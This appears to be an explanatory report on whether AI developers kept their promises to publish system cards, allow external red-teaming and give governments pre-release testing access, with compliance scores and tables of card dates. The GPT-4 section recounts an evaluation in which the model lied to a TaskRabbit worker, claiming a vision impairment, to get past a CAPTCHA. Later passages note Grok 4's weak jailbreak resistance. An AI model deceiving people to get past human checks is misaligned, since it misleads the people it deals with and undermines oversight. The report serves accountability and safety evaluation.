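# Have AI developers kept their safety norms? System cards, external red-teaming and government testing before release

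## What are the three norms, and how did they spread after 2022?

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. After 2022, the leading ones adopted three safety practices for releasing a new model: they publish a document on its capabilities and risks, let outsiders attack and test it before the public can use it, and give government testers early access. No law required these practices at first. Companies followed one another's example and made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. They made the best-known of these between July 2023 and May 2024. Competition has since grown and new models arrive faster, which raises the question of whether the companies still keep their promises.

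### What the practices involve

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, safety tests, risks and safeguards. Some firms call theirs a model card or a safety report. The card that OpenAI appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a fair example. It lists twelve areas of risk, including hallucination (fluent statements that are false), privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For several of these, OpenAI printed answers from an early version with minimal safety measures beside answers from the version it launched. Readers can use these pairs to judge the safeguards, including where they failed. When a tester requested a program that rates people's attractiveness by gender and race, both versions offered a way to write it.

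Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. External red-teaming is done by people outside the company. It is one kind of external testing, which includes any safety evaluation by outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a campaign runs. The company decides which risks to look into first and recruits people who know those fields. It chooses which version of the model to give them and provides instructions and an interface. The red-teamers then try to make the model misbehave, recording each prompt and answer, the type of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. Staff can later turn these records into automated tests. Red-teamers sometimes find problems that would be hard to predict without using the model. For example, testers of GPT-4o,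 a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found cases where it answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.

What testers can learn depends on which version of the model they get. A raw model without safeguards gives an early indication of capabilities and risks, but it is awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. If some or all safeguards are in place, testers can try to get around the model's refusals. Only the released product fully matches what users get, but testing it can't inform the decision to release it. To measure dangerous capabilities, testers may need a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

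Government testers receive pre-deployment access, meaning access before release, and the same choice of which version to test arises. The British tester is UK AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute and now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. None of the early promises of access gave a government the power to stop a release.

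### From the model card to GPT-4

The document is the oldest of the three practices. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to every trained model they release. It was written with fairly ordinary classifiers in mind, and its two worked examples were a smile detector and a model that flags toxic comments. It suggested nine sections, from basic details and intended use through data and metrics to ethical considerations and caveats. It also called for test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, out of concern that models performed unevenly across them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and buyers could learn very little about such failures from whatever documentation came with the systems.

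The model card template has no obvious place to report whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standardised reporting of evaluations, likewise criticises the template for having a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. OpenAI improvised one in its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, where it credited model cards as an inspiration but often covered the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

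The GPT-4 card is also the natural place to start a history of outside testing, although OpenAI had used external red-teamers since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. Those who worked on weapons found that the model cut research time compared with ordinary search engines, in some cases by several hours, but that its longer technical answers were often vague or wrong.

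The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested it on component tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. It hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. But ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never tested the final version, which was better in some of the relevant respects. OpenAI reported both limits in the system card and wrote that a reliable judgement would require fine-tuning and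 access to the final version. ARC's evaluation team, now METR, published a note that same month on its tests of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's model, Claude, so a second developer was already giving outsiders access for testing.

### What the companies promised

Governments then asked developers for commitments. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

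In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The summit produced a chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which names ten countries and the European Union alongside Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a longer corporate text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The copy in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese firm to sign at the summit, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found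 similar language on red-teaming and transparency in a separate set of Chinese industry commitments.

On each of the three practices, the texts contain the following.

| Practice | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A public report for "all new significant model public releases" within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial tests | Transparency as part of developers' responsibility; no promise of a report | Public reporting on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; a safety framework before the next summit |
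| External red-teaming | Internal and external red-teaming for "all major public releases" within scope, with independent experts | External evaluations before and after deployment, with a role for governments in seeing that they happen | Internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" |
| Early government access | No promise; companies "work toward information sharing" with governments | Collaboration with governments on testing the next generation of models; no type or length of access | No direct promise; companies should consider home governments' evaluations "as appropriate" |

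The scope clause narrowed the White House commitments the most. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that this excluded a model merely as capable as GPT-4. "Current" can also be read in two ways. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level and the commitments cover nearly every later flagship. If it refers to the day of release, the threshold rises with each more powerful model, and a company in second place could release model after model without having to report on any of them. In September 2023 the White House changed the test to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This addressed the problem of the company in second place, but still left out the small,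 cheap version of a flagship, which is weaker by design.

Within that scope, the commitments called for red-teaming of "major" releases and reports on "significant" ones, but nobody defined either word, so a developer that calls its new model an update can argue that it owes neither. The reports had no deadline. Companies could also withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible, an exception that is sensible for weapons instructions but could also be used to withhold much else. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that, under the accompanying fact sheet, "independent experts" would do part of the testing. The commitments didn't specify who would choose those experts or whether they could publish.

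The commitments made at Bletchley were softly worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. Governments accepted a role in external evaluations of models "developed within their countries". On a strict reading, this gave the British hosts little claim on the American companies that made up most of the list. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the summit's other text, only encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" on documentation.

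The Seoul definition of frontier AI is wider than the White House one because it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, not only those that exceed them. Much of the rest is looser. The signatories promised transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and they judge for themselves when those exceptions apply. They also undertook to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. The White House commitments listed what each report had to contain. The Seoul commitments have no such list and instead emphasize a safety framework, which is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024)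 counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one by December 2025.

Loose wording can be defended because in 2023 nobody had a settled method for testing these models, as the companies noted in the White House text, and a detailed rule might have fixed a poor method in place. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let firms pilot different approaches. But they object that vague wording leaves no way to tell whether a company has done what it said, and that the White House created no mechanism to check. They had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company, and the average score was 53%. Their objection seems right to some degree for all three texts, since a commitment can leave testing methods open and still define "major".

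### When a practice becomes a norm

A practice is a norm when others expect it and a firm that departs from it has to justify itself. Signing up to a practice does not by itself make it a norm. A developer that always announces its models on Tuesdays has only a habit, because nobody would ask it to explain a move to Thursdays.

On government access to models, companies had to answer for the Bletchley agreement as the public understood it, which was firmer than the chair's statement. In the UK government's press release issued the same day as the statement, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release, and argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". The press accepted this account. Computer Weekly's report on the Seoul summit, *AI Seoul Summit 16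 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, said that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment and that, according to Politico, three of them had not yet done so. The magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough. Yet the chair's statement does not single out four developers or oblige anyone to hand over a model by any date.

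The Seoul signatories put part of this into writing. They accepted that their approach might change as the science developed, and promised to make any such change public and give their reasons. A signatory that does so can revise how it meets the commitments without breaking them.

### Four measures

A practice is kept if the company still does it as fully as before, and dropped if the company no longer does it. It has thinned if the company still does it, but later, for fewer models, in less depth or with less independence.

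- Coverage: which models the practice applies to.
- Timing: whether it happens before, at or after launch.
- Depth: what the testers examine, with what access and for how long, and how much the developer discloses.
- Independence: who controls the test and the publication of its results.

GPT-4 falls short on some of these measures, which matters for any claim of decline. Outside experts were at work months before launch, so it did well on timing. Its coverage had gaps because OpenAI left image input and custom fine-tuning out of the system card. The testing was considerably deep across many subjects, but ARC's was limited. It was only modestly independent, since OpenAI picked the experts and reported the findings in its own document. OpenAI also conceded that its selection leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

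Suppose a hypothetical developer, Halden, releases one flagship model in March and another in October. Both times it brings in outside testers before launch and publishes a system card on launch day. In March, three groups have six weeks with a helpful-only model and publish their own reports. In October, one group has five days with the finished product, and Halden summarises the result in two sentences of its card. Both releases would score the same on a checklist of coverage and timing, although the external testing in October was shallower and less independent.

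## Which written promises were kept, and which were rewritten?

The commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI developers stayed in place when the president's executive order on AI was rescinded, as Wang and colleagues point out. The signatories had said they would follow them until regulation covered the same ground. Whether they have done so is a separate question. Developers can, however, rewrite their own safety frameworks whenever they like, and four of the largest did so during 2025 and 2026. They mostly kept or extended their promises about testing and publication, but they cut back their promises about stopping.

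### Compliance with the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, giving a point for each indicator on which they found evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

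OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. xAI never signed, so it has no score.

Two of the eight commitments directly concern system cards and red-teaming. Companies scored an average of 64% on public reporting and 35% on red-teaming. Eight companies showed evidence of external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every area the commitment lists, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, for agreements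 that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

These averages understate how well frontier developers did, because they include some signatories that largely do not develop models. Six signatories belonged at the time to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 81% for public reporting and 67% for red-teaming.

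A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. That is a fair test of the commitment to report publicly, but a weaker test of red-teaming, because a company could test its models thoroughly, publish nothing, and score zero without breaking its word. Microsoft's zero for external red-teaming may reflect what it published more than what it tested. Wang and colleagues also cite the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the seven original signatories about their promises for MIT Technology Review in 2024 and heard back from six. She found signs of progress on red-teaming but less on public reporting. The study's scores put the two in the opposite order, although the researchers regard her findings as broadly in line with theirs.

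The scores can also overstate a company's performance, since a yes-or-no indicator ignores how deep the testing went. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether any company was getting better or worse.

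### What the AI Safety Index can and cannot show

The most cited source on change over time is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth and latest edition appeared in July 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (readiness for extreme risks from future systems), governance and information sharing.

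Seven outside experts then gave the grades. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains within their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
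|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four fell and one rose, but some of the changes were smaller than the letter grades suggest. On the American grade scale that the institute uses, a C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. (One line of the institute's text still gives OpenAI a C+.) The test also changed between editions, as the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI failed to return the questionnaire, which gave the panel less information and also counted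 against the company on a separate indicator.

The overall grade is an imprecise measure of the three practices this report covers, because it also reflects watermarking, user privacy, whistleblowing policy and much else. In the more relevant domain of risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, partly for the external testing that a later section examines.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panellists share its concerns. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, responded to the July results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator in the scoring records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling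 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with a political demand.

A panel less worried about the danger would probably have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+. The ranking depends less on the panel's outlook. The claims about what companies have published are more reliable still, since anyone can check them against the documents.

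Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It argued that outsiders can scrutinise such models and customers can build their own controls into them. The objection has some merit, because several indicators reward safeguards that only a company running its own service can maintain. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul two years earlier. Z.ai, which made the same promise under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, had not published one either, according to the Future of Life Institute.

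### Promises to stop

In its most serious finding about the leading companies, the institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

These pledges were based on public commitments made at Seoul, where the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company put the details in its safety framework, and comparing the earlier and later versions shows the changes most clearly.

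Anthropic made the strongest initial commitment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded the safety measures the policy required. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said the change replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, contingent on competitors, and had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

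Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, the world may become less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. In the same revision, it committed to disclose more, and it now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The institute credits it with committing to outside review of those reports and of its compliance with its own procedures. The panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine.

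OpenAI made its change earlier. Under its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, it would deploy a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower, and would not continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did, it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

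Those conditions make the clause narrower than the phrase "competitor-dependent" suggests. A rival's carelessness does not by itself release OpenAI from its obligations, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object. Still, OpenAI decides whether each condition has been met. The institute's reviewers add that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on such decisions.

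Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 provided for pausing deployment or further development, or adding protocols, if a model came near a critical capability before the matching safeguards were ready. In its February 2025 revision, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of comparable models applies them. Securing a model against theft, for instance, does little good if thieves can take an equally capable one from another company. The institute's reviewers consider the earlier pause commitments effectively void, but they credit later additions to the framework on manipulation, misaligned models and the use of new models inside the company.

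Meta's February 2025 framework called for the company to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that Meta couldn't reduce, and to withhold release if the risk was "high". By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta had also weakened its commitment to pause. Its reviewers praised the newer framework for fuller threat modelling, but objected that it narrows the range of risks covered, doesn't disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

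The reviewers saw the same principle behind all these revisions, that a developer need not apply its rules strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones. Any one company can defend that principle for itself, but it works badly when every company adopts it. Suppose two developers reach a dangerous threshold in the same month, and each has promised to stop only if it is well ahead of the other. Neither stops, because neither is well ahead, whereas both would have stopped under the old wording.

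That comparison assumes that companies would have honoured the old wording. If a developer knows it would not stop unless its competitors did, it is better to say so than to leave an empty pledge on its website. Anthropic disclosed and explained its revision, as the Seoul commitments call for. But under those commitments, the promise to hold back a dangerous model did not depend on what competitors did. A company that adds this condition has taken back part of its promise, even if it is candid about its intentions.

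In the months before the July edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three statements were conditional on several well-resourced companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

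### Promises to test and to publish

Promises about publication and testing fared better than promises about pauses in the same revisions. The institute lists no comparable retreat on publication or testing among its main findings. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe.

OpenAI narrowed its promise to test in April 2025, when it rewrote its framework and dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks. The institute's reviewers also complain that thresholds are rarely quantitative. A company may then promise to test for a capability without anyone outside knowing which result would count as alarming.

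Developers have also made new promises about testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access". International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would do the same, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Employee-like access would go well beyond what ARC had with GPT-4. The article also lists several new products from the same companies in the following weeks, including two Anthropic models within ten days.

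The reasons companies gave for conditional pauses help explain the difference. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue falls further behind every week. One that publishes a system card, or gives outside testers two weeks of access, gives up much less, and readers benefit from the system card whether or not competitors publish theirs. The argument that a safeguard is pointless unless everyone adopts it is therefore fairly strong for a pause but weak for a safety report.

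A developer can leave a written promise unchanged without keeping it. The wording of the frameworks provides little evidence about missing system cards or shortened tests, which are matters of practice.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest set of written promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed an earlier set in 2023, did not sign this one.

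The accord fills a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models don't hack into technical systems or use them in unintended ways.
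- An internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these and to see that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They added that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually.

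The accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments on some points. It covers models still in training, whereas the earlier text applied mainly to new releases above a capability threshold, and it gives the board a defined job. But the signatories did not promise to publish a safety report, to let outside experts attack a model before launch, or to give government testers access. A separate voluntary scheme, which the president ordered in June 2026, deals with government scrutiny before release. If a model fails its audit, the signatories promised to fix the problem, but not to withhold the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing methodology, so each company must find its own.

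Much therefore depends on who sees the auditor's findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that body can impose consequences. The board committee might meet all three, but it belongs to the company it is supposed to hold to account. The four layers provide for reports to the committee but not to the public. Unless a company chooses to publish its auditor's findings, a study like that of Wang and colleagues could establish little more than that the company has hired an auditor.

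The agreement to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. The analysis notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The issue extends beyond the accord because leading developers now say they would pause only together, and antitrust lawyers look for agreements among competitors to hold back.

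Members of the president's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, two months after the signing, and the two sides added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that day to review compliance. The 2023 commitments set no deadline for their reports, so these dates at least make it possible to tell when a company is late. No deadline had passed when the two sides met, and the statement announced no completed audit.

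## Does every major model still get a system card?

Since the spring of 2025, nearly every major model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has had a system card. Google and xAI each published one card well after the model came out, and a few releases never got a card of their own. Much less safety documentation is available for Chinese developers' models and for AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with little human supervision.

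### Release dates and card dates

The table below lists a sample of 33 releases. It includes new versions in each developer's main model line if the developer's own pages, a news report or an outside list gives at least the month of the release or the card. It also includes smaller releases that critics said had no card, but excludes image, audio and robotics models. An update or addendum to an earlier card counts as a card.

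Some dates in the table are less precise than others. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, shows when each card was last updated, not when it first appeared, so the table marks those dates with "by". Anthropic (2026) gives only the month of each release on its Transparency Hub. For most OpenAI and Meta models, the table uses Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent site that turns system cards into trading cards and gives one month for each model. A question mark means that the date, or the gap, is unknown.

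| Model | Released | System card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2023 | ? |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | none of its own | no card |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | ? |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | ? |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | yes | ? |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 11 December 2025 (update) | ? |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | yes | ? |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | yes | ? |
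| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | yes | ? |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | yes | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | yes | ? |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | May 2025 | ? |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2025 (addendum) | ? |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | yes | ? |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | ? |
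| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | yes | ? |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | yes | ? |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | late March 2025 | after 9 April, by 27 June 2025 | at least 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | by 18 November 2025 | ? |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | none of its own | no card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | by 19 February 2026 | 0 |
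| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | by 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (announced) | by 13 October 2026 | at most 13 |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | by 9 April 2025 | ? |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | yes | ? |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | yes | ? |
| **xAI** | | | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | ? |
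| Grok 4.20 | ? | 7 April 2026 | ? |
| Grok 4.5 | ? | 14 July 2026 | ? |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |

In this sample, 11 of the 12 releases from 2025 and 19 of the 20 from 2026 have a card. Both shares probably overstate coverage, because Free Systems lists only models that have cards, so the sample would miss a model that never got one and drew no complaint. Earlier versions of Grok are an example. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released them without publishing any safety testing. Coverage has therefore improved for xAI.

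Only six releases have exact dates for both the launch and the system card. Grok 4's card came out 42 days after launch, and the other five, all from 2026, came out on launch day or earlier. Two outside summaries, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and one by Digital Applied (2026), record this timing for the two Anthropic releases. The median gap for 2026 is zero days, but 2025 has too few exact dates for a median. These figures don't show that developers became faster. Journalists take care to date late cards but rarely report punctual ones, so the dated cases from 2025 are mostly late.

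The developers' own lists are of little help for 2023 and 2024. Google gives no dates for its Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 cards, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card* page mentions an addendum for Claude 3.5 without dating it. The addendum does show that Anthropic had extended an older card to cover a new model before releases came so close together in 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI now often covers a new model in an update or addendum to an earlier model's card. It covered GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), where it explained that its approach to safety was largely the same as for the previous two models. Its page of recent cards, *Deployment safety*, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

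### The disputed releases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that it had still not appeared a week later. The article also reports that, earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its research agent, Deep Research, weeks after launch.

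Google later published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the White House commitments set no deadline, so it can argue that it kept its word. But the delay matters because a business or public body that has to decide at launch whether to use a model can't consult a card published afterwards. Outside researchers also can't question the tests before people start relying on the product.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next month it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that includes GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objects that OpenAI runs these tests itself and chooses what to share, although the same is true of most of what is in a system card. A more specific problem is that OpenAI described the hub as a snapshot and referred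 readers to its system cards for the details, but GPT-4.1 had no card.

xAI had the longest delay in the table. *Grok 4*, a page in Microsoft's cloud model catalogue, gives the model's release date as 9 July 2025. Nolan found no card eight days later, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his question about which tests xAI had run was fair, and nobody outside the company could answer it.

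Meanwhile, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said on a subject when they asked for its opinion. xAI acknowledged this and tried to correct it. Microsoft ran its own evaluations and found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it offered in the same way. Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

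xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links to a Grok 4 card whose file name carries the date 20 August 2025. The company has published cards more regularly since then, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) bears the date 12 August 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which xAI published under its trading name, Grok 4.6 went on the European market that same day. Five days later xAI revised the card and corrected several results, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. Anthropic has had to make corrections too, as the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows. A launch-day card may contain mistakes, but a dated changelog lets readers see what the company got wrong.

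The Gemini 3 Deep Think case is harder to settle. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends more computation on a problem. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google had committed to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any such evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, which supported releasing the update.

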